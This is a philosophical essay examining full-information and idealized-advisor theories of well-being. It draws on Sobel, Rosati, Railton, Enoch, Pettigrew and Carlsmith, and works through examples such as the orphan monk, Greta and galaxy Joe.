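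Shemmer's demand for a standard still needs an answer. Railton can say that A+ imagines being in A's place, so that ordinary concern for himself replaces goodwill. But people's concern for how their own lives go is mixed with their concern for others, and separating the two is the same problem as in the earlier case of the woman at the fire.

### Whether anyone could act on the advice

Philosophers who study reasons for action have a related worry about advisors. Bernard Williams defended internalism about reasons, the view that a person has a reason to do something only if they could decide to do it by reasoning soundly from motives they already have. He argued for it partly by claiming that a reason must be able to explain an action. If the risk of hitting her opponent is a reason for the squash player to leave the court, it must be possible for her to leave because of that risk.

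Robert Johnson objected in 1997 that Smith's advice model breaks this connection. The angry player's rational self can want her to leave the court without wanting to leave a court. The player may not notice the risk she poses, and her rational self would pose none, so possibly neither wants to leave. Johnson, as quoted by Tubert, says that having a reason to do certain things on this model "does not imply that anyone at all desires to do those things". He therefore prefers the example model.

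Sobel agrees that the connection breaks, but he keeps the advisor and rejects internalism. He calls a reason fragile if the actual self has it and the idealized self lacks it. Some reasons may be *superfragile*, meaning that nobody could both have the reason and be moved by it. His example is a distinctive taste that people are glad to have tried once but never want again. Someone who has tasted it would advise a newcomer to try it, but the taste itself could never motivate either of them.

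Tubert tries to keep both the advisor and internalism. Her advisor reasons soundly but must hold fixed the actual self's capabilities and unmotivated desires, meaning those that do not depend on other desires through reasoning. Suppose a woman wakes up wanting a day at the beach, and wants to take the number 5 bus because she thinks it goes there. If the bus doesn't go there, the advisor ignores her desire to take it and keeps her desire for the beach. Since all the advice starts from motives she already has, Tubert argues, the considerations behind it could move her to act, even if they in fact don't.

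This seems to answer Johnson in the squash case, as long as the player can notice her own temper and would rather not injure anyone. It also explains why the advisor doesn't tell her to shake hands. Tubert says we wouldn't advise someone to open their wings and fly to work, and a handshake is equally beyond this player. As for Sobel's strange taste, Tubert replies that someone the person trusts could convince them it was worth trying.

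A trusted friend is less help in the surprise party example, which Mark Schroeder made familiar. A man loves surprise parties, and one is waiting for him in the next room. A friend can get him to go in by saying "trust me", but can't tell him about the party without spoiling it. So he can go in, but not *because* there is a surprise party. Robertson defends the connection between reasons and possible motives against such "finkish" cases, in which learning the facts behind a reason would destroy the reason.

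The party would still be good for him, whoever is right about reasons. A theory of well-being can therefore use an advisor without adopting Williams's requirement, and there is some reason to avoid Tubert's version of it. David, the traveler in Zhuang's example, has never listened to music, so he might have no existing desire that a music festival would satisfy. An advisor who had to start from his existing motives could not recommend the festival, however much he would love it once there.

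## Whether there is one fully informed self

An advisor can recommend the music festival to David only if the advisor knows what being there would be like for David. David has never listened to music, so it isn't obvious how any version of him could know this without going. The difficulty is greater when the choice is between whole lives. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this difficulty makes the full-information approach unworkable, because no way of informing the advisor produces an advisor who can compare the options fairly.

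### Learning what a life is like

The simplest method is to give the advisor reports. The orphan monk can stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener. His advisor could read everything about kitchens, including cooks' diaries and accounts of what happens in their brains during a busy dinner service. Sobel objects, as crazy88 and the co-author summarize him, that nobody can evaluate some lives without experiencing them. Reports work best when they describe something close to what the reader already knows. Someone who has eaten a mild curry can form a fair idea of a hotter one. A man who has never earned a wage or fallen in love has much less experience to draw on when he reads about people who have done both.

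Shemmer points out that a person can have complete information about two movies, and understand all of it, without knowing what effect either would have on them. The advisor could be given a prediction that the monk would love kitchen work, but would learn from it only how another version of the monk would react. The theory would then need to describe that version and explain why his reaction counts.

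A defender might appeal to the unqualified imaginative powers that Railton gives A+. But if A+ can imagine exactly what thirty years in a kitchen are like, A+ has in effect had the experience. The defender must then still explain how one person could have the experiences of many different lives.

On the serial model, the advisor lives the lives in sequence and remembers each one when the next begins. Suppose the monk's advisor spends forty years as a cook and then starts again as a novice. The actual monk doesn't know what he is missing, and his ignorance affects his whole experience of the monastery. A novice who remembers forty years of restaurant work cannot live that life. He may find the silence a relief after the kitchen, or he may miss his wife, and neither feeling is part of the life he is trying to assess. If he lived as a monk first, the memory of growing old in the monastery would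 color his life as a cook instead. An advisor who brings his memories into a life doesn't experience it as the monk would, but without them he can't compare it with the others while he is living it.

On the amnesia model, the advisor lives each life with no memory of any other, then recovers all the memories together and compares the lives. Sobel considers this the most plausible way to supply the necessary experience but thinks it still fails. The advisor now remembers having been a devout monk, an ambitious cook and a contented gardener, and he judges all three lives from a standpoint that none of these men had. He may remember that the monk's night prayers moved him to tears but now feel only embarrassment, and it isn't clear that the embarrassment is a better guide to the prayers' value than the tears were.

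Sobel also suggests that the process might drive the advisor insane. One could stipulate that he stays sane, but crazy88 and the co-author reply that perhaps anyone who stayed sane would be too unlike the monk to speak for him. The insanity objection seems the weaker one, since it relies on a guess about how an ordinary mind would respond to an experience no ordinary mind will ever have.

Shemmer puts the problem more strongly, arguing that to compare the lives, the advisor would have to occupy conflicting points of view simultaneously, which is impossible. This seems to ask too much of a comparison. Nobody can fully taste chocolate and strawberry ice cream at the same instant, yet people know which they prefer. An advisor with a perfect memory could revisit any moment of either life and compare how good each one felt. But a full-information account depends on which life he *wants* for the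 monk, and people can remember exactly how good something felt without wanting it back, as many former smokers do.

### An advisor without a character

Comparing flavors of ice cream is easy because the taster stays the same. Norlin (1995), reviewing the philosopher Connie Rosati's article *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* under the same title, explains why Rosati thinks comparing lives is different. Someone who eats licorice ice cream ends up with the same tastes as if they had chosen peach. But suppose a woman is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness, in which she never notices what they feel. She is choosing which of her sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Her advisor must be easily moved by other people to appreciate the first life from within, and unaffected by their feelings to appreciate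 the second, including its peace and quiet. Rosati argues that an advisor who could do both would have to change so readily that she would have no personality of her own, and so no basis for preferring either life.

Norlin replies that Rosati does not prove that such an advisor is impossible, and only shows that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. An actor can play a tender nurse one night and a callous landlord the next, and still go home as himself. The advisor might likewise return to a settled character between lives. But that character would then influence her ranking. A warm advisor would probably look back on the obtuse life with horror, while a cooler one might remember it as restful. So even if the advisor is a possible being, there seem to be several possible advisors, and a full-information account has to say which one counts. The natural choice is the one with the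 woman's own character, but her character is part of what she is deciding about. (Rosati argues separately that the actual woman might not care what any of these advisors wanted.)

People face real choices of this kind. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a child. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes how he has struggled for more than a decade to decide whether to adopt. He values time with his friends and would have less of it as a parent. But he has seen some of his friends become parents and come to value time with their child more than time with friends, though they like their friends as much as ever.

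On Paul's view, someone in Pettigrew's position cannot know in advance what being a parent would be like for him. A full-information account seems to solve this problem by giving his advisor the experience, but the experience may also change the values by which the advisor judges it. There can be an advisor who knows what parenthood is like and has a parent's priorities, but perhaps not one who knows this and still has Pettigrew's present priorities.

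### Informed selves who disagree

People's values also change gradually as they age, and this is the basis of Sobel's "too many voices" objection. Idealizing someone at twenty, at forty and at seventy may produce three advisors who know the same facts but give conflicting advice. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can make a binding commitment now to give 10 percent of his pension to effective charities after he retires. He wants to, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. He doesn't seem to be missing any fact at either age. His younger idealized self would probably want him to commit, and his older one would want him not to.

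A person's last self has a lifetime of experience, which is a reason to defer to it, but different choices lead to different last selves. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel, and her later self would regret either choice. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise above the level of the book, and she will wish she had never bothered. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards, know that the novel would have met them, and wish she had written it. Crazy88 and the co-author think that privileging any one moment is ad hoc, and that anyone who expects the idealized selves to agree has to argue for it.

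Even one person at one moment may have several idealized selves. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too might call this brainwashing, but after reading it she would say that it had helped her see the truth. If full information includes the contents of every book, her idealized self has to read it.

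Her idealized self also has to know what it is like to spend a year nursing in a refugee camp, and the order of the two experiences may matter. If she nurses first, she has particular patients in mind when she reads the novel, and she finds it clever but cold. If she reads the novel first, she nurses with her new outlook, keeps her distance from the patients, and goes home still an egoist. Both versions have read the whole novel and nursed for the full year, but the first would want the actual woman to give away much of her income, and the second would want her to keep it. This is path dependence, in which the outcome of idealization differs with the order in which facts and experiences arrive.

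Sobel describes precautions against such effects in a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers could cleanse the person's palate between flavors, keep them equally hungry throughout and vary the order. These precautions make sense because the person already likes each flavor to some degree, and the order of tasting only interferes with that liking. The altruist's case is different, because what she takes from the novel becomes part of how she responds to the patients, and removing its influence would mean making her forget the book.

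The result may vary even if the order is fixed. Shemmer imagines a fully informed person who undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require. With the same information and equally good reasoning, that person could have remained an unbeliever.

### Three advisors and four lives

Suppose the monk has three idealized selves, who differ only in the order of their experiences. They rank life in the monastery (A), in the kitchen (B) and in the garden (C) as follows:

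| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor 1 | A | B | C |
| Advisor 2 | B | C | A |
| Advisor 3 | C | A | B |

Each advisor is consistent, but majority voting gives no winner. Advisors 1 and 3 prefer A to B, advisors 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and advisors 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever life the monk leads, there is another that two of his three advisors would prefer for him. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in his eighteenth-century work on elections.

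Requiring unanimity avoids the cycle but gives no ranking. Advisor 2 denies that A is better than B, Advisor 3 denies that B is better than C, and Advisor 1 denies that C is better than A. The reverse comparisons also fail, since each has only one supporter.

In a fourth possible life, D, the monk leaves with a swindler and spends forty years working off a debt in a quarry. All three advisors rank D below A, B and C, so their full rankings are ABCD, BCAD and CABD. The monk can therefore rule out leaving with the swindler, though he still doesn't know whether to leave the monastery.

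### Living with the disagreement

A defender of full-information accounts might call this the right result. A good definition of "bald" leaves some heads unclassified, because baldness is vague. If there is no fact about whether the monk would be better off as a cook or as a gardener, the correct theory of well-being shouldn't supply one. Even Shemmer, who insists that a definition must give determinate answers, allows that more than one state of affairs may count as good for someone and doesn't expect a theory to single one out.

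This reply could save the definition, but only if the gaps in the theory's ranking match gaps in well-being itself. The advisors' disagreement does not look like a near-tie, because slightly better food in the monastery might not settle it. All three advisors could agree that the monastery with better food beats A, while Advisor 2 still ranks it below the garden. The lives would then be incomparable, which may well be true of monasteries and gardens. But it is hard to see why they should be incomparable merely because imaginary versions of the monk had their experiences in different orders, since that order seems to have nothing to do with how well any of these lives would go for him.

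A more exact version of the reply is that one life is better for a person than another if and only if every admissible idealization ranks the first higher. If each idealization ranks lives consistently, the shared ranking will be consistent too, though it will leave many pairs unranked.

Much then depends on which idealizations are admissible. Admitting more of them may remove some of the verdicts that all the advisors share, but can never add one. Suppose a fourth advisor came to love the hardship of the quarry and ranked D first. No option would then be better than D. If the advisors' preferences determine whether D is bad for the monk, we cannot use the badness of D to conclude that something has gone wrong with this advisor and exclude him. We need to find a fault in the way he became an advisor, such as a false belief or a damaged memory.

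Carlsmith's examples suggest there may be no such fault. Besides the novel, he describes a machine that induces bliss, whose users regularly come to see time in it as the highest good. It gives the brain strong rewards, but of the same kind as those from travel or romantic love. Anyone who excludes the machine from the idealization seems to rely on a prior view about what is good for people.

Shared verdicts work better as evidence of what is good for the monk. Someone who uses them this way can draw on everything else they know about quarries, and may reasonably dismiss the enthusiast. Agreement among advisors with different histories is better evidence than any one advisor's opinion, much as agreement among witnesses counts for more if they haven't spoken to each other. It isn't conclusive, because all the advisors started out as the same monk and may share his blind spots.

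### Adding up the advisors

Pettigrew would combine the different selves instead of waiting for them to agree. He proposes that people make decisions using a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. He is writing about rational choice and not about the definition of well-being, but the same calculation could be applied to the monk's advisors. Suppose they score the four lives from 0 to 10:

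| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Advisor 2 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Advisor 3 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 19 | 16 | 0 |

With equal weights, the kitchen wins and the cycle disappears. But the advisors' preferences do not determine how their scales compare. If Advisor 3 cares twice as much about these differences as the others do, we should double his scores. The totals for A, B and C then become 23, 20 and 26, so the garden wins. Doubling his scores doesn't change any of his preferences, even between gambles. Crazy88 and the co-author note that comparing the advisors' scales is a version, within one person, of the old problem of comparing well-being between people.

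Pettigrew considers several ways of making the scales comparable. One is the Zero-One Rule, which scores each self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. The table follows this rule, except that its maximum is 10. But the rule treats a self who hardly cares which life he gets as if he cared as much as a fanatic.

The selves also need weights. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri has offers to train as a police officer or to work as a conservation officer. The conservation job suits her present values, while police work would frustrate her because it leaves very little room for self-direction. But she expects joining the police to make her value conformity more. Police work would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation would suit her present ones. She should choose conservation if she gives most weight to her present self, but the police if she gives enough weight to the self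 she would become there.

Someone who defines a person's good by such an average has to explain what makes one set of weights correct. The advisors' preferences can't determine this, because the advisors may also disagree about the weights. Someone who uses the average only as a guide has an easier task, because they can try several reasonable scales and sets of weights and trust the answer more if it stays the same. crazy88 and a co-author propose a parliament of simulated selves, which would replace the fixed weights with voting and trading.

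### When advisors might agree

Advisors are most likely to agree on how good a life feels from the inside. If two people could relive exactly the same lunch and dinner, with the same palate and mood each time, they should agree on which was more enjoyable, because the enjoyment is part of what they relive. The monk's advisors could use the amnesia model to rank his possible lives by how satisfying they felt. Any of them should produce much the same ranking, provided that he remembered the lives accurately.

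This sort of convergence might save a definition, but the definition would amount to the old view that well-being consists in pleasure. The advisors would be reliably reporting facts about pleasure that would hold even if there were no advisors. The advisors also might not want the most pleasant life for the actual person. A man might learn that the most pleasant of all his possible lives was the one he spent as a cheerful murderer, and reject it.

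Krister Bykvist also rejects the idea that a person's preference between two lives determines which is better for them. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, he argues that what matters is how they feel about a life while leading it, not how they would have felt about it if they had never led it. The value of life in the monastery would depend on what the man thinks of it as a monk, and the value of life in the kitchen on what he would think of it as a cook. Nobody has to appreciate both lives at once, so Sobel's amnesia model and Rosati's chameleon are unnecessary. But a man whose bad choice removed the desires that would have made him regret it would apparently do very well on this view. We would also have to compare how strongly the monk and the cook approve of their lives, which raises the same problem of scales as Pettigrew's average.

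Another option is to require less information. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts on which a person knows everything about their options, and that Rosati might accept an account that requires only what the person is capable of knowing. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also regards the fully informed version of the theory as untenable. He defends a version based on the preferences people are able to form from accurate information and considered judgments, and he allows the amount of information required to vary with the person and the choice.

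This works well for Harsanyi's patient, Ron, who prefers the wrong medication for his pneumonia. He doesn't need to try each drug, and almost any sensible way of informing him would lead him to choose A. It works less well for the monk. He could talk to some cooks, spend a month in a kitchen and come to prefer a cook's life on good information, but if he had spent the month in a garden instead, he might have preferred a gardener's life.

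## Whether the advisor's verdict has authority over the actual person

If every possible advisor agreed that the monk should leave the monastery and become a cook, he could still ask why he should care what they want. When a doctor tells Ron to take medication A, the advice has authority over him because he wants to recover from pneumonia and the doctor knows how. But the monk has never wanted the life his advisors recommend, and they recommend it because of experiences he hasn't had.

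### A person without empathy

Rosati's case against such advisors begins from internalism about a person's good. Sarch (2010), in *Internalism about a person's good*, defines this as roughly the view that something can intrinsically add to a person's well-being only if that person is capable of caring about it. Railton accepts a version of this view, writing that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that a person's good might fail to engage him in any way. Much of the appeal of desire theories comes from the same thought, since on these theories nothing is good for people regardless of what they could want.

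One of Rosati's examples, as Norlin reports it, is a person who freely points out her friends' faults and failures. Call her Greta, and suppose that she has no empathy. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Something can be good for Greta only if it connects with what she can care about.
2. On a full-information account, her good is whatever her advisor wants for her, so the advisor's wishes must be something she can care about.
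3. To grasp fully what Greta's options are like, including the discomfort she causes, the advisor must be able to empathize with her friends.
4. An empathetic advisor will care about things that Greta does not, and Greta may be unmoved by what such a person wants for her.

If so, something may be good for Greta on a full-information account even though neither it nor the advisor's recommendation means anything to her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order black bottom pie.

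Some of the advice would still motivate Greta. If she wants her friends to keep inviting her to dinner, the advisor can tell her that her remarks are driving them away, and she can act on this without feeling anything for them. The argument concerns a different kind of advice. The advisor knows what it is like to be close to people whose feelings one shares, and wants Greta to have this for her own sake, though she has never had it or missed it.

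Norlin sets aside whether real people would care what their advisors wanted, because he regards it as an empirical question. Many people probably would care, at least out of curiosity. But a definition of a person's good has to hold for everyone, so even one person like Greta would be a problem for it.

### When a hypothetical wish is relevant

Internalism would be too strict if it required people to care already about what is good for them, because a thirsty person who mistakes a glass of bleach for water doesn't yet care about avoiding it. It would be too loose if it required only that people would care under some conditions or other, since a hypnotist might be able to make someone care about almost anything.

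Rosati therefore proposes a two-tier requirement. The person must be someone who would care about the thing under certain counterfactual conditions, and she must accept those conditions as relevant to her. Whether she accepts them depends on how she would respond in what Rosati calls ordinary optimal conditions, in which she is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. She need not want the thing itself, but she must care that she would want it under the counterfactual conditions. A man who hates exercise may have no desire to run, but still be moved by hearing that he would want to if he knew the state of his arteries.

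This gives the right answer in the easy cases. In a calm moment the thirsty person would certainly care what he would want if he knew what was in the glass, and Greta would not care what she would want under hypnosis. It is harder to predict how she would regard the wishes of an empathetic advisor. She might say, in Rosati's words as quoted by Shemmer, that the fully informed person is "not really her".

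Rosati doesn't think this complaint is decisive. She allows that the advisor need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as the advisor's standpoint answers "those concerns that led us to seek the bird's-eye point of view". The advisor's authority then depends on what the person wanted to know. If Greta has begun to wonder whether other people get something out of friendship that she doesn't, an advisor who has experienced both kinds of friendship can tell her. If she has never wondered, the advisor is answering a question she didn't ask. Rosati also warns that becoming fully informed would change someone so much that they might acquire repugnant character traits, which would give even a person who had asked for the advice a reason to distrust it.

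In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), Don Loeb argues more generally that these theories try to combine two intuitions that no single theory can satisfy together. The motivational intuition is that a person's good must be tied to what moves that person, and the epistemic intuition is that people judge their good better when they know more.

The two intuitions are compatible in the case of the bleach, because the new fact changes only what the thirsty person thinks of the glass, not his desire for water. They conflict when new experience gives someone new intrinsic desires. Each such experience makes the advisor better informed about the options but less like the person who has to choose between them. Many people might have advisors who were both wise and recognizably themselves, but a full-information account can't guarantee this. Nor can it leave out the experiences that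 cause this conflict, since they were supposed to explain how pineapple could be good for someone who has never wanted any.

### Better off dead

An advisor may also become a worse judge by experiencing a much better life. Sobel worries that an advisor used to a far richer life might decide that the actual self would be better off dead. A mathematician may feel she would be better off dead than living with a brain injury that left her able to enjoy only food, music and company, although someone who had always lived like that might be quite content.

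An advisor who judges that her actual self would be better off dead makes the mistake of comparing the actual life with her own much better one while treating death as neutral. Suppose, for illustration, that we can score lives on a scale where 0 is no better and no worse than being dead, and that the actual self's life scores 60 and the advisor's scores 1,000. Going back to the actual life would be a drop of 940, which might well horrify the advisor, but death would be a drop of 1,000. Measured from the same starting point, the actual life is still better than death by 60. Loss aversion doesn't explain the verdict, because doubling the weight of both losses leaves them in the same order.

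A defender has more trouble saying this if the advisor's wishes *define* the actual self's good. There is then no independent score of 60 for the advisor to get wrong, and if she wants the actual self dead, death is best. The defender has to find a fault in how she formed the wish. Railton's version offers one, because under it the advisor must consider what she would want if she were in the actual self's condition and circumstances. She would then have no memory of the richer life, so she would not experience the contrast that horrifies her. If she recommends death because of that contrast, she is not judging the life as the actual self would live it. This defense works only if she can set her memories aside when she imagines the life, and Railton doubts that an advisor can do this completely.

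### Galaxy Joe

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith points out that philosophers often treat full information as something an ordinary human could acquire with modest changes. Taken literally, it would require a memory and powers of representation far beyond any human's. He therefore imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a computationally optimal brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's enthusiasm is as hard to trust as another advisor's despair.

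Galaxy Joe shows ordinary Joe his ideal world. Intricate patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines, which are computing something Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe can't explain the world's appeal. He says it is a bit like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and thinks the short answer to whether it is conscious is probably no. Joe can create either this world or one full of happy puppies playing in the grass. When he leans toward the puppies, galaxy Joe warns that choosing them would be a "mistake of truly ridiculous severity".

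By hypothesis, Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced him. Carlsmith doubts that this is enough to give galaxy Joe's verdict authority over Joe. He considers someone deciding whether to euthanize their dog, Fido, who could in principle ask what Fido would want with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It seems strange to give the answer much authority over what happens to Fido, and stranger still to do the same with a galaxy-brained ant. If humans are different, a defender of the full-information account needs to explain why.

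Failing to understand an advisor can't be the whole problem. A six-year-old doesn't understand why her adult self would want her to learn fractions, and her adult self is probably right. The child still has some reason to trust that judgment, because most of the adults around her are glad they learned some arithmetic, and she will become an adult herself. Joe has never met another galaxy-sized mind and will never become one, so he has much less reason to trust advice he doesn't understand.

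The example also covers more than well-being. Carlsmith is asking what is valuable relative to a person, which includes what they should want for the rest of the world, and a universe of mirrors may do nothing for Joe's own life. If galaxy Joe were asked only what would be good for Joe's life, he would have to recommend something suited to a human mind. Suppose he recommended thirty years of watching a certain pattern of light. It is hard to believe this would be good for Joe if he would be bored the whole time, whatever galaxy Joe saw in it. If Joe would find it delightful, he could understand that as a reason to try it without having the concepts of a larger mind.

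### Ideals the person already has

Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives. People have ideals about what kind of person to be, which can conflict with their current motives. Greta may be indifferent to her friends' feelings and still wish she were a warmer person. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are part of a person's motivational system. The advice can then reflect Greta's wish to be warmer, and she has a reason of her own to listen to it.

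This seems right for people who want to change in the direction the advisor recommends. It doesn't help if Greta is proud of her bluntness and considers tact a form of dishonesty, because counting her ideals would then only strengthen her resistance. Even if she wants to be warmer, she may also want to keep saying whatever she likes. Carlsmith shares Smith's doubt about favoring desires about one's desires, and anyone defending a theory that favors her ideal over that desire needs to answer it.

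Beaulieu also argues that full information would change a person's motives for the better, so the changes don't undermine the advisor's authority. If "for the better" means that the advisor understands more, Rosati can agree and still ask why the resulting desires should matter to Greta. If it means that the new motives are better for Greta, Beaulieu needs a standard of what is good for Greta that doesn't come from the advisor, since otherwise the argument uses the advisor's judgment to establish the advisor's authority. Carlsmith notes that somebody brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might also look back on the process as enlightening.

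### Rejecting internalism

One could instead deny the first step of Rosati's argument. Sarch examines five arguments she gives for internalism and concludes that none succeeds. He agrees that the two-tier version is the best formulation of internalism, but argues that it is false because no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it.

Hedonism can conflict with internalism. A lifelong ascetic might, at his calmest and best informed, attach no importance to what he would want if he had tasted every luxury, yet still enjoy a warm bath. A hedonist would say that the enjoyment is good for him, whether or not he accepts any hypothetical conditions as relevant. A strongly committed internalist could conclude that hedonism is false. But if every other theory also fails the internalist test, it becomes more likely that the test is wrong.

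Without internalism, the advisor's recommendation can be right about Greta's good even if she could never care about what it recommends. However, giving up internalism also removes one of the main reasons for consulting an advisor. If close friendship can be good for Greta regardless of what she could care about, a theory can list friendship among the things that are good for people. The defender then needs another reason to make her good depend on anybody's desires, including those of an idealized self.

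Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, keeps internalism but applies it only to goods that a person already has. Her example is Samia, a newspaper writer who takes no pleasure in writing, finds it depressing and draining, sees no value in it and does it only for the money. It is very hard to believe that writing is intrinsically good for Samia now. Hawkins concludes that something can be good for a person at a given time only if the person responds positively to it then, has a continuing positive attitude toward it, or would respond positively if aware of it.

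Hawkins places no such condition on choices. The best choice is the one that leads toward the best continuation of a person's life, and the person may not recognize it as good, especially if it requires a great change. This fits David's case well, since the festival could be good for him even if he isn't drawn to it beforehand and doesn't care about an advisor's opinion of it, as long as he would enjoy the music once there. If Greta could develop empathy, and would then value being close to her friends, choosing to develop it may be good for her even though she sees no point in it today. If she never could, she would care as little for that kind of closeness as Samia does for writing, and the advisor would be wrong to recommend it.

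Hawkins doesn't claim to prove internalism and says philosophers' intuitions about it divide sharply. The dispute also extends beyond theories that idealize. *Ideals From A Distance*, a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, argues that idealization is neither necessary nor sufficient for a theory's recommendations to be alienating. A list of goods that includes chess could alienate a person who can't stand chess, even though the list involves no idealized self. Telling someone that their glass contains bleach idealizes them slightly but doesn't alienate them.

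### Limiting what the advisor knows

Norlin limits the advisor's knowledge to what the person is *capable* of knowing, which is a more direct way to keep the advisor from becoming a stranger. Rosati's own ordinary optimal conditions already describe a modest idealization. An advisor of this sort is much like the actual person on a good day, when they know the relevant facts, and most people have some respect for the opinions they hold on such days.

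Much depends on where the limit falls. Brandt restricts the relevant information to what is available, and Loeb objects that restricting it to the science of a person's day would give "an implausibly relativized account of individual good". Before doctors knew that water could carry cholera, a Londoner could have known every available fact and still been willing to drink from a contaminated pump. It would be odd to conclude that avoiding the pump became good for Londoners only after the discovery. Norlin's limit avoids this result, since a Londoner in 1840 was capable of understanding that the water was dangerous.

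But there are two ways to understand what a person is capable of knowing. If it includes whatever they could learn through experiences that would transform them, Greta's advisor may become empathetic again, and Greta can again ask why she should listen. If it includes only what they could take in and accept as they are, the advisor keeps their authority but can correct fewer mistakes. Norlin thinks the differences among informed-desire views are fairly small. For someone who already accepts that a person's good depends on their own standpoint, he thinks choosing between full and limited information is mostly a matter of working out the details. But for some people, whether they have made a mistake at all depends on these details.

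Shemmer gives an example of an error that the stricter limit can't correct. A man hates gay people, liberals and intellectuals. His hatred reflects his deepest emotions and most central desires, rather than false beliefs that someone could disprove. After two weeks stuck on an island with a gay man, his advisor respects gay people, wants to move to San Francisco, and thinks that prejudice is keeping the actual man from being happier. Most of us would agree with the advisor. But the actual man would conclude that the island had driven the advisor insane, and no evidence that he could accept would show otherwise.

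An advisor who must meet Shemmer's demand for a justification can still warn this man not to drink a glass of petrol, but can't tell him that he would be happier without his hatred. Shemmer reaches this result without assuming internalism, so rejecting internalism would not let the advisor correct him about his hatred.

The restriction also protects people from advisors most of us would not want them to follow. In Shemmer's reverse case, a gay man's advisor tries a relationship with a woman, comes to find homosexuality disgusting, and wants the actual man to start changing his desires. The advisor says that his new delight and disgust feel just like ones the man has had before, but nobody can check this. The man therefore has no good reason to take the advice, and on the stricter account he learns nothing about his good from it. An account that let the advisor's experience on the island override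 the first man's hatred would need a way to stop this advisor's experience from counting against the gay man's desires.

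## Why idealized desires should count for more than actual ones

Someone could choose an idealization in which the two weeks on the island correct the first man's hatred, without the other advisor's experience changing the gay man's desires. But to choose it for that reason, they would already have to know what is good for each man, which is what a full-information account is supposed to determine. In *Why idealize?*, the philosopher David Enoch (2005) argues that everyone who thinks idealized desires make things good faces a similar difficulty.

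### Enoch's watch

Subjectivists about well-being think that people's desires make things good for them. If they are right, there seems to be nothing for improved desires to be more accurate about. By contrast, if you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge your watch's battery, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows, and a charged watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the position of the hands determined the time, even a watch with a dying battery would always be right, and accuracy would give you no reason to charge it.

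Enoch considers four ways a subjectivist might justify idealizing, which Sobel summarizes. The most natural is that informed desires track a person's good more reliably than uninformed ones do. Enoch accepts this justification, but only for someone who believes there is an independent fact about a person's good to track. It is therefore available to people who treat informed desires as evidence of what is good for a person, but not to those who define a person's good by them.

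The subjectivist might instead defend idealizing on the ground that it gives the right answers, for example that the bleach is bad for the thirsty person and the pineapple would be good for Sobel. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that many different theories could fit the same answers, so a theory needs something else in its favor. Sobel doubts that philosophers idealize in order to get the right answers. He points out that critics often complain that nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want, and someone rigging a theory to reach a conclusion they already accepted would hardly choose such an obscure procedure. This is a fair point about the philosophers' motives, but the answers are obscure only in the hard cases, and easy cases like the bleach are what make idealizing attractive.

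A third possible reason to favor idealized desires is that people already idealize when they justify their judgments. Someone unsure about a job may imagine a working day in detail, and then place more trust in what they want. Lewis defended his theory partly in this way. Enoch thinks the best explanation of the practice is that people believe, perhaps falsely, that there are facts about value independent of their desires, and that vivid imagination helps them find those facts. A subjectivist rejects the belief in such facts, and so cannot rely on a practice that makes sense only if that belief is true.

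Finally, the subjectivist could concede that ordinary thought about value assumes independent facts, argue that there are none, and offer informed desire as the best replacement. Enoch admits that his arguments don't apply to this revisionary account. He concludes only that no other kind of account is likely to justify its idealization without being ad hoc. This is a large concession, since Sobel counts Brandt, Lewis, Railton and Williams among those who offered their theories as revisions of this kind. But a revisionist still has to show that ordinary thought is mistaken and explain why informed desire is a better replacement than actual desire.

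Enoch thinks subjectivists have a natural reason to prefer actual desires. Railton wanted a person's good to engage that person, and Enoch takes this to mean the person as they are, not an imaginary advisor. He says no subjectivist would bother to idealize if actual desires gave the right answers.

Sobel replies that people rarely feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse because any preference formed that way would be foreign to them. It is also unclear which actual desires Enoch's subjectivist should count. Donald Hubin would count only intrinsic ones, but Enoch says that this restriction needs a justification just as much as idealizing does. By default, then, every desire would count, including desires that rest on a mistake about the means and cravings that the person hates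 having, and counting those seems a poor way to keep people from feeling alienated from their own good.

### Wanting the option as it really is

Sobel's own answer is that informed desires can reflect a better understanding of what an option would be like, including how it would feel. There are facts about this whatever anybody wants, so informed desires can be more accurate in this respect without being accurate about value.

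A woman longs to marry her high school sweetheart because she pictures a happy marriage, but the one she would get is unhappy. Sobel accepts that in an ordinary sense she does want to marry him. But she would lose this desire if she pictured the marriage accurately, so in another sense she does not want the marriage she would get. If people benefit by getting what they want, it is reasonable to require that what they get is the thing they want. This reason for informing her does not depend on knowing whether the marriage would be good for her.

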